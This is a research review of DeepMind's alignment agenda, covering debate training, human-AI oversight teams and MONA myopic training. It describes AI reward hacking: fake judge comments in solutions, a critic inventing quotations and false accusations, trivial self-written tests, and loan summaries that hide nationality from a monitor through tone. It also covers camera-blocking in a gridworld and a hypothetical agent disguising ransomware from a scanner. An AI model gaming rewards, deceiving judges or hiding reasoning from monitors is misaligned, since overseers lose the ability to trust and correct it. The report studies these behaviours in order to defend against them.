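In ordinary RLAIF, the model solves a problem and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. In the debate version, a second copy of the model, Bob, reads the solution written by the first copy, Alice, and criticises it. The judge reads the solution and the criticism, then votes eight times. Each copy's reward is its share of the votes, so if six votes go to Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. Both roles share the same network, so training improves solving and criticising together. Each copy can reason privately before writing the text that the judge sees.

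Without Bob, Alice learned to cheat by inserting comments written to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the correct answers for much longer, and Alice did not develop the same tricks. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her for correct answers directly. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by relying on an AI judge. The researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training,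 so a method whose accuracy falls after its peak is risky.

Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter, and only about half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. Slower learning could delay cheating, though it would not by itself explain the higher peak.

#### Bob's tactics

Bob also exploited the judge's preference for long answers. In early trials without a word limit, his criticisms became longer and longer until he won on almost every problem. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but they also prevented him from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some such way.

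The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely accusing her, in capital letters, of misreading the question. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy close to its level with the stronger judge and no reply. An extra round therefore helped here, unlike in the 2024 study, although Alice also used capital letters and accusations in her replies.

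Bob had little reason to be honest about a correct solution, because the rules rewarded him only for persuading the judge that Alice was wrong. Training taught him to attack correct solutions even when his instructions told him to confirm them. In the original 2018 proposal, by contrast, both debaters could give the true answer. The 2026 experiment shows that an adversarial critic can teach a solver to be more accurate, but the critic did not learn to be honest.

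In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward Bob for persuading the judge of the truth, whether that meant defending Alice or criticising her. Bob improved slowly at this, but learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was his only task. The difficulty was therefore in persuading the judge, which fits the team's suspicion in 2024 that the judges were limiting how well debate worked.

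Other experiments from 2026 had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Wells and colleagues trained debaters in a similar way and made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false criticisms, and this got worse as training went on. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could largely solve from the start, and restricted the model's reasoning. DeepMind's team thinks these choices may explain the difference. Gould and colleagues imitated training by selecting the most successful of several arguments. Adding a critic helped, but selecting for a more successful critic added little.

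### Which parts of DeepMind's plan these experiments support

The 2025 plan relies on AI criticism making an overseer's verdicts more accurate. The evidence for this is good when the debaters can show the judge information the judge would otherwise lack, and weaker when the judge already has the same information as the debaters. The 2026 training experiment also supports the more specific proposal that an older model could supervise a newer one with the newer model's help. The experiment used one weak judge and one stronger model in mathematics, so it did not test whether errors would build up over successive generations of models.

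Some evidence also supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In both 2024 studies, models were generally more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. But their developers had already trained them to be honest, which may have made them unusually bad at defending falsehoods. Training on debate could remove that weakness.

DeepMind tested malicious debaters in one experiment by instructing Alice to give wrong answers and, in some runs with the weakened judge, instructing Bob to mislead the judge too. Alice soon learned to ignore her instructions and solve the problems, because that earned more reward, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as usual. Bob continued to invent errors. Kenton and colleagues describe the test as relatively mild. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal the model has learned, so the experiment provides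 little evidence about how a deceptively aligned model would behave.

The judges in these experiments read the whole exchange, whereas the judge in the theorems sees only a single path through a much larger argument. The stories and mathematics problems were also short enough to leave little room for obfuscated arguments. In mathematics, the judge also had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and finding a flaw in her reasoning did not settle that. The judge might therefore still have to solve the whole problem, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

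DeepMind wants to use amplified oversight on tasks such as open-ended research, long records of an agent's actions, and decisions that involve people's values. These tasks may have no answer key for measuring whether debate is working. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether their results carry over to these tasks, because a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one when there is no calculation to check.

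## Do people and AI judge better together than apart?

DeepMind's plan keeps people involved so that human values keep guiding what AI systems learn. *Human-AI Complementarity*, the DeepMind study that looks at this most closely, gives two further reasons. People and AI tend to make different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit an AI judge may not fool a person. An AI able to scheme could also sabotage its ratings. An AI that predicted human verdicts well enough might in principle replace them, but someone would still have to check the predictions, and people's values change.

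Keeping a person in the process does not by itself improve judgement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgement, describes an experiment in which doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In another experiment, radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received wrong advice that supposedly came from an AI.

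Researchers call it complementarity when a team of people and AI judges better than either would alone. Teams usually judge better than the people alone, but not better than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

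Teams of people and AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one set of experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy, an AI managed 73%, and the team reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. This is a bad sign for amplified oversight, which is meant for AI that is better than its overseers. However, most of the experiments used older and narrower systems.

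### Dividing the cases

There are two main ways to combine people and AI. In rater assistance, an AI gives the rater a critique, some evidence or a suggested answer, and the rater decides. In hybridisation, people and AI judge separately and a rule combines their verdicts, for example by using the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence is high and a person's verdict otherwise.

Suppose an AI and a person judge the same 100 answers, with these invented results:

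| Cases | AI correct | Person correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 on which the AI is confident | 72 | 60 |
| 20 on which the AI is unsure | 10 | 15 |
| All 100 | 82 | 75 |

If the AI decides the first 80 cases and the person decides the other 20, they get 72 + 15 = 87 right, more than either gets alone. This works because the person, though worse overall, is better where the AI is unsure. It also requires the AI's confidence to indicate where its mistakes are. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 20 cases would be a random sample, and the AI would get about 16 of them right while the person would get 15. Dividing the cases would then be slightly less accurate than using the AI alone.

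*Human-AI Complementarity* tested this on fact-checking. DeepMind's researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users, and treated the majority verdict of three trained raters as the truth. They trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to split each sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations and reach a verdict. They ran this model 50 times on each sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid attempts that agreed with it as its confidence.

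The AI was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 human raters, recruited online and with no special skill at fact-checking, averaged 75.1% individually, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the 89.3% figure may be slightly too high.

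### Which kinds of help mislead raters

The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on the sentences where the AI was unsure, with about 72 people in each group and a tenth group working unaided. They looked for over-reliance, which they defined as raters doing worse with help than without it on the sentences the AI got wrong. The main results for the 280 sentences were:

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
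| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Better | Lower, but not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Worse |
| All of these and confidence | 84% correct | Worse |
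| Arguments for both verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing raters quotations without the AI's conclusions was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. A quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The arguments for both verdicts, a simple form of debate, did not cause over-reliance, but raters may have ignored them. The arguments were very long, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

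Some raters could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their verdicts right. Even so, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict deferred to it when it was wrong.

A further round collected enough ratings from raters who saw quotations to take a majority vote on each sentence. Dividing the cases between them and the AI then gave 91.3% accuracy, the study's best result. The quotations may not explain all of this result, because people from earlier rounds could take part again and had more practice. In a later round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Dividing the cases now gave 90.3% when raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw quotations. Showing raters everything the AI had produced lowered their accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. So help that is useful to beginners may not help experienced raters, or may make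 them less accurate.

### Do people still add anything as models improve?

Rishub Jain, who co-led DeepMind's study, went on to lead two studies of a wider range of tasks. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), compared GPT-5-mini with people recruited online. The model scored 68.9%, and the people scored 49.9% by majority vote. Dividing the questions between the model and the people gave 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. There was little room for improvement because the people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On questions about spotting deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

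Xu and colleagues also had the model split each question into subtasks and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped on some tasks but not with detecting deception. For example, when given a conversation about gardening, the model produced subtasks about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

The second study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found more room for improvement. It used 3,957 items related to oversight, such as judging whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Groups of three people scored 62.5% by vote, and Anthropic's model Sonnet scored 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have scored 78.0%. People's errors overlapped less with a model's than two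 models' errors did with each other, which is an argument for keeping a human rater instead of adding a second AI. But the researchers deliberately picked tasks that are hard for models, so people would probably correct a smaller share of a model's answers in ordinary use.

No rule they tried came close to a perfect rule. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, models, types of help and measures of confidence, and counted only the rule that did best on the test items for each combination. Even so, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

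Raters who saw three possible answers from the AI model Sonnet were right on 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with 36.7% for unaided raters. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the items Sonnet got right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that the raters corrected fewer of its errors. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy was 81.2% with this help and 89.7% without it. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause, but the pattern matches the over-reliance in DeepMind's experiment.

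Combining separate judgements has worked better in medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI systems were more accurate than either kind alone, because their errors differed and tended to cancel out. An assistant can remove this benefit by passing its errors on to a person who hasn't yet made up their mind.

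*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) reaches a related conclusion in theory. A person who does not notice that the AI used the same evidence they did will count that evidence twice, and a more capable AI can then make the team less accurate. People may also trust an AI too little. In the data the paper examines, AI help raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave the AI's advice only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

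### Learning when to trust an AI

People might learn when to rely on an AI if they found out afterwards whether it had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and found that only 10 of the 74 gave participants this feedback. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, teams did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. With both, teams tended to do better, though the estimate was uncertain and no study had varied the feedback experimentally.

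*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that tried to persuade them of a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an AI with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

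Raters who oversee very capable AI will often have no correct answers to check its work against. Developers could let them practise on questions with known answers, but the AI may be reliable on those and unreliable on the questions that matter.

Explanations are a poor substitute for feedback. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%, and of wrong ones from about 54% to 57%. Seeing arguments both for and against the answer raised acceptance of correct answers to 68% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to about 47%. That is encouraging for debate, but each group had only 25 people, and those who saw both sides still judged only 60% of the answers correctly.

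Training can make an AI more misleading. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on an imperfect reward taught models to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators of wrong answers. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the models became more accurate, but people's approval of their work rose only slightly or fell.

### Correcting for raters' biases

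DeepMind's plan lists several weaknesses that training might exploit. Reward models often favour longer answers, partly because these tend to be more informative and the model learns to reward length instead of information. Raters may also prefer length for its own sake, especially when they are tired, do not care about the task or cannot follow the content. They also tend to endorse answers that agree with their own views, which teaches models to tell users what they want to hear. Other possible biases include overweighting whatever comes first or last and a general tendency to agree.

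The plan suggests that developers could avoid situations in which a bias is likely to be extreme, or model how people judge and use that model to infer from a biased verdict what the person would have decided on reflection. For example, if developers knew that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, they could adjust the reward to cancel that preference.

It is hard to tell how much of a preference is bias. Suppose raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time. They may value the extra detail or may be using length as a shortcut, and their choices would look the same either way. Developers who try to remove the bias will penalise useful detail if they correct too much and reward padding if they correct too little. For factual questions, they can measure the bias with pairs of answers whose quality they already know. For questions about values, the raters' verdicts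 are much of the evidence about which answer is better, so there may be nothing independent to compare them with.

According to the plan, learning a model of the relevant biases is an ambitious approach, and new biases are likely to become important as the rating gets harder. A correction based on today's tasks could therefore miss the new ones.

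## How does myopic training deal with cheating that overseers cannot see?

Myopic training is for bad behaviour that overseers miss even with the help of amplified oversight. It changes the rewards used in training so that the AI gets no extra reward for a scheme spread over several steps.

Shah and his co-authors also mention satisficers, which settle for the first good-enough action, and quantilisers, which choose at random from, say, the best 5% of actions. They expect both to reduce performance too much, because they weaken every decision the AI makes. Myopic training limits only how far ahead an action's consequences count in training.

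DeepMind's version of myopic training is MONA, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues introduced in *MONA* (2025). In a blog post about the paper, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah compare the actions people can evaluate to the area lit by a spotlight. Amplified oversight tries to enlarge that area, while MONA tries to give the AI no reason to leave it.

The method targets a form of specification gaming that Farquhar and his co-authors call multi-step reward hacking. The AI gets a high score through a strategy its developers would not want, and at least two of the strategy's steps are necessary for that score but not sufficient alone. Such cheating is hard to detect because early steps can tamper with the evidence people use to judge later ones, or lead to situations no person has seen before. The researchers hope to leave the overseer with the easier problem of judging one limited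 action at a time.

### What each kind of training rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI works through a task in n steps. At step t it takes an action and receives a reward, rₜ. Training adjusts the policy to choose the action with the highest expected value of

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗrₙ

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward at the next step, rₙ is the reward at the last step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 1, a reward at the last step counts as much as one at the next step. An action that earns nothing by itself can therefore be worth learning because it sets up a large reward later. This is how AlphaGo could learn its 37th move, and how an AI could learn to tamper with its own evaluation.

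Under MONA, training chooses the action with the highest value of

rₜ + Aₜ

The new term, Aₜ, is the overseer's approval. It estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task, and the overseer gives it without seeing how the task turns out. The formula does not include later rewards. The AI can still learn to carry out long plans, but its foresight has to come from the overseer's judgement of each step.

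To do this, developers let the AI complete the whole task, split the record into single steps and add the approval to each step's reward. They then run the usual training algorithm as if each step were a separate task.

Take an AI that writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests, and the program's score depends on how many of those tests it passes. With invented scores and γ set to 1, the AI's choice of tests looks like this:

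| Tests the AI writes | Approval of the tests (A₁) | Later reward for the program (r₂) | Total under ordinary training | What MONA counts when the AI chooses the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Easy | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Both kinds of training use the same scores here, so the total reward in ordinary training includes the approval. Ordinary training still favours the easy tests, because they raise the reward at the second step so much. MONA also rewards the AI at the second step for passing whatever tests exist, but that reward doesn't affect how the AI learns to write tests, so MONA favours the thorough ones.

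The overseer only had to find the easy tests less useful, not recognise them as a trick. If the overseer had given both sets 0.8, ordinary training would have rewarded the easy tests by 0.4 more, and MONA would have rewarded both sets equally. But if the overseer had mistakenly rated the easy tests higher, MONA would have trained the AI to write them.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this point by tracing which events can affect the quantity that training maximises. Under ordinary training, an AI can gain by controlling any later state of the task and any later reward, but under MONA it can gain only by controlling the immediate result of its current action and the scores for that action. It therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

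The idea of training on approval goes back to Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed agents". RLHF for chatbots is similar, since raters usually score one response at a time and later events do not change the score. MONA applies the same principle to agents that take many steps, and can also use environment rewards within a short horizon.

Scoring each step does not by itself prevent hidden cheating. In process supervision, developers often score every step but still train the AI on the total score, so it can learn a process that looks good at each step and also sets up a cheat.

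### Easy tests, slanted summaries and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks they designed to make multi-step cheating possible and easy to measure. In the main comparisons, ordinary training and MONA used the same scores and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

In the coding task, which worked like the example above, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. A copy of the model that did not change during training scored each test for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered. The program's reward was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers used their own tests for each problem only to measure how good the programs really were.

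With ordinary training, the measured reward rose while the programs did badly on the researchers' tests. After about 500 training steps, the AI often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the program returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the AI earned a lower measured reward but did better on the researchers' tests. It wrote more varied tests and sorted the list properly. This pattern held across ten training runs with each method.

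Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers had to tell it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They acknowledge that this probably affected what the model explored and learned. In early versions of the task, the model rarely tried to cheat, and both kinds of training produced safe behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what happens once an AI discovers a cheat, but not how often AIs would discover one.

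#### Loans

The second task tested whether an AI would hide its reasoning from a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A frozen model monitored the summary and reduced the reward if it mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality.

In the researchers' setup, the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. Judging applicants by whether their income exceeded their expenses gave the correct decision only 70% of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1 point, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

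With ordinary training, the AI scored almost perfectly and the monitor found practically nothing to penalise, but the AI was conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed a Welsh woman to an English woman and left everything else the same, the summary described the same finances more doubtfully. In a wider test, they swapped the nationalities but kept the correct decisions the same, and the AI's score fell sharply. The MONA-trained AI scored about 0.4 whether or not the nationalities were swapped.

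The penalty does not seem to have caused the hiding. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding the AI for mentioning nationality, and the AI still hid it. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the AI reluctant to mention nationality, so slanting the tone was easier to learn. If so, developers cannot prevent hidden reasoning just by not training against a monitor.

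Another check showed that the cheating became a two-step scheme during ordinary training. Early on, a frozen model could use the slanted summaries nearly as well as the AI could, presumably because a negative summary makes any reader more likely to reject the loan. Later the AI did considerably better than the frozen model, so it had learned to coordinate its two steps.

#### The camera

The third task used a four-by-four grid instead of a language model, which allowed episodes of up to 50 steps. An agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole, for 1 point. A camera pointed at the hole, and the episode ended when it detected a box going in. The agent could cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole for 2 points.

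To generate approval, the researchers calculated the best policy for an ideal reward that penalised the second box. They used that policy's expected future reward from each position as the approval score. Then they varied how far ahead the agent was trained to look. An agent trained to look one step ahead did not cheat, but agents with long horizons learned to block the camera.

Adding random errors to the approval made the agent less reliable at the task. A longer horizon restored its performance, and even with large errors, at least one horizon let it do well without cheating. The researchers could find that horizon because they knew what the cheat was. When they changed the task so that the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons became safe. Developers who do not know how many steps a cheat would take have to choose a cautious horizon.

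The researchers also started one set of runs with an agent that always cheated, and it stopped cheating after training with MONA. This suggests that MONA does more than keep agents from ever trying the cheat.

The auction task, which the researchers left out of their main results, was inconclusive. Two AI agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including signalling through the size of their first bids, but never settled on one, so there was no cheating for MONA to prevent.

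These results are good evidence that MONA works as intended when multi-step cheating earns more reward. Shah and his co-authors count the language-model experiments as a test in frontier AI systems, but both experiments used tasks with only two steps. According to the blog post's discussion thread, the team had tried more realistic tasks and found it very hard to get ordinary multi-step training to work on language models at all.

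### How outcomes can leak back in

Approval must not depend on what the action actually led to. Farquhar and colleagues showed why with a variant of the loan task. They scored each summary by having a frozen model decide the loan from it and checking whether the decision was correct. Each step was still trained separately, but the score for the first step, the summary, now included the result of the second, the loan decision. The AI again learned to slant its summaries because the slant influenced the frozen model.

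They describe a range of ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the action would help the overseer complete the task personally | Excludes plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| How useful the action looks if the AI continues from there | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| The forecast of a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from cheating |
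| The result when the overseer completes the task, usually in a simulation | The AI may steer the overseer into completing a cheat |
| The result when the AI completes the task in a simulation | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The result when the AI completes the real task | The same as ordinary training |

They expect the second option will often be the right one, and they used it in their main experiments. People can often recognise a useful step they would not have thought of, and this option takes advantage of that. For example, a programmer may see at once that a test covers an important unusual case.

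A reader of the blog post suggested a variation in which a trusted, weaker model makes the decisions and a stronger model earns reward when the weaker one rates its advice highly. One of the researchers replied that if developers also trained the weaker model to succeed at the task, it would learn to accept whatever the stronger model advised and stop constraining it. Rewards for real outcomes would then shape the stronger model's advice through the weaker model.

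Most of the approval in the camera task came from a perfect calculation, which real overseers cannot match. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the calculation with machine-learned approval. Using the original data, Heath first confirmed the contrast between the two kinds of training for a neural network, which cheated in 91.5% of episodes with ordinary training and in none with MONA. Heath then trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval.

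| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with calculated approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned approval did not lead to cheating, but the agent failed at the task most of the time and had little opportunity to cheat because it could barely push a box into a hole. The best run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. As Heath acknowledges, longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the cheating back. The setup also differs from the situation MONA is meant for, because a classifier that predicts cheating needs examples already identified as cheating.

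### What developers give up

An AI trained with MONA will almost always score lower on the reward its developers measure, because ordinary training maximises the total reward and MONA does not. In the loan task, ordinary training earned an almost perfect score and MONA earned 0.4, and the whole difference came from using nationality. In other tasks, MONA might lose reward by missing excellent plans that the overseer could not appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an AI trained this way would be unlikely to find AlphaGo's 37th move.

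Google DeepMind's researchers do not think that relying on overseers' approval limits MONA to human performance. In principle, with perfect training and very accurate approval, the AI will do at least as well as an expert if approval reflects the expert's expected future reward, and it will learn the best possible strategy if approval reflects that strategy. An AI might also outperform people by working faster, or by thinking of a new plan and explaining convincingly why it would work.

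One reader asked why developers would not let the overseer choose the actions. The researchers answered that in both language-model tasks the AI's true performance rose during training, so it was learning to do better than the frozen model it started as. This evidence is stronger for the loan task, because in the coding task the AI was told to program badly and the model that scored the tests was not, which gave the scoring model an advantage at the start.

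Another reader asked why companies had not already adopted MONA if it worked. Shah declined to speculate about their reasons, but said he could suggest improvements to how any AI laboratory was run. He added that there was not much serious reward hacking in early 2025, so developers probably should not use MONA yet. The paper gives the same advice and recommends better monitoring first.

The researchers expect monitoring to become less reliable as AI improves. They imagine an agent that earns money with a computer and discovers that it can send ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A scanner catches the outgoing code, and the developers penalize the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm. The agent may then learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing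 the code would not look useful to the overseer. The paper compares training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

### Cheating that remains possible

MONA does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. In the coding task, the AI sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. This did not earn a higher reward in the end, but only because such programs were long and the researchers penalised length. The fake judge's comments in DeepMind's 2026 debate experiment were also single-step cheating, because they were part of one solution that received one score. Debate reduced that cheating and MONA could not have, which supports DeepMind's decision to treat the two methods as complements.

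An AI can also exploit the overseer's approval. A reader of the blog post worried that an agent trained on approval would learn actions that impressed its judges but accomplished nothing. Shah thought this unlikely for a fairly weak agent. He gave the example of an agent asked to book a table at a restaurant. If the overseer carelessly approved a click on the menu, the overseer could approve going back at the next step. The agent might be inefficient but would still book the table. Shah also suggested showing the overseer the immediate result of each action, which seemed safe to him and would prevent many simple errors.

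His reply is less reassuring if the agent is superhuman, because the overseer may not recognise its mistakes even afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the AI still has fewer ways to deceive and less opportunity to do damage in a single step. Caleb Biddulph's gridworld experiments and the language-model tasks do not test this, because none of them involved an agent trying to deceive a person. One commenter who had worked on the project proposed using debate to decide which step to approve, which would combine DeepMind's two methods.

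The argument also depends on the size of a step, which developers can choose. The paper advises keeping steps well below the size at which an AI could do unacceptable harm in one step. Shah thought a step could contain perhaps 100 clicks for a weak agent using a computer. A strongly superhuman agent might be able to do serious harm in a very short step, and nobody knows how short a step would have to be to be safe.

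Even an AI trained perfectly on the MONA objective might cheat over multiple steps, because a sequence of actions could look best to the overseer at every step and still end in a cheat. A shorter horizon can also lead to more reward. In a small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91, because the first happens to choose the better path. Still, the researchers think an AI is much less likely to come across a harmful long-term scheme by accident than by optimising for one.

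A model could also acquire long-term goals that its training never rewarded, and it might then use a single step to commit its later selves to those goals. Richard Ngo raised concerns of this kind in a 2020 post, *Arguments against myopic training*, and Farquhar, Lindner and Shah consider them reasonable. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes how an agent that cares only about the present might still make a sacrifice for its later selves. It might reason that its earlier selves faced the same choice and decided the same way, so its own sacrifice would imply that they had made the same one for it.

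Training with MONA would not reward any of this, but it might not remove it either. MONA therefore addresses specification gaming, and DeepMind still needs other methods for goal misgeneralisation.

### Why the benefit is hard to prove

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind's plan describes two kinds for misalignment, one arguing that the AI is not capable of serious harm and the other that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the AI attempted it. Myopic training supports neither argument directly, because it is meant to make the AI less inclined to cheat.

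Shah and his co-authors acknowledge a more basic difficulty: myopic training helps most where people would not notice a problem. Suppose a developer trains one agent in the ordinary way and another with MONA, and reviewers find no cheating by either. The ordinary agent may have been honest, making MONA unnecessary, or it may have cheated without the reviewers noticing. Either way, the developer sees the same results, probably including a higher score for the ordinary agent. The developer can measure that difference in score but not how much cheating MONA prevented.

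Farquhar and colleagues could measure the benefit because they kept tests and correct answers out of training. A developer with equally good checks for a real task could often use them to improve the reward, and would then have less need for MONA. Without such checks, a developer would have to rely on evidence from artificial tasks with known cheats, and show that the real task is similar enough for the results to carry over.

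## Does the approach depend on AI doing its own safety research?

Amplified oversight depends on AI by design, because AI critics, debaters and judges do much of the checking. Having AI invent and test new safety methods is a bigger step. If AI speeds up AI research, Shah and colleagues expect it to take on more of this work, since safety research would have to keep pace. They write that their approach, though not primarily aimed at building an AI that can do safety research, "can be specialized to that purpose".

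The last step in OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan was to have AI do alignment research. In 2023, its Superalignment team set out to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, lead author of DeepMind's 2018 paper on reward modelling, led the team. They argued that people would not be able to supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so existing methods would not scale to superintelligence. The team later collapsed, and Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic.

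Under its approach, DeepMind would oversee an AI researcher with the same methods it would use for an AI that writes contracts or code. A developer with OpenAI's goal of building an automated researcher, by contrast, has to get that researcher right before much else in its plan can proceed.

### When would AI research speed itself up?

The case for taking acceleration seriously rests partly on a model from growth economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the amount of research effort. The growth rate of A is

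(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × I^λ / A^β

Here θ is a constant, λ sets how much extra effort raises the growth rate, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computing power, c. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers do twice as much research, so I equals c × A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller.

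Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to research, and the threshold is 1. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The model then gives these times:

| Returns to research (r) | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.83 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.9 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.25 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months |

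With r at 1.25, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many occur within eight years in the model. Some limit would stop the growth long before that, but efficiency could still increase enormously first.

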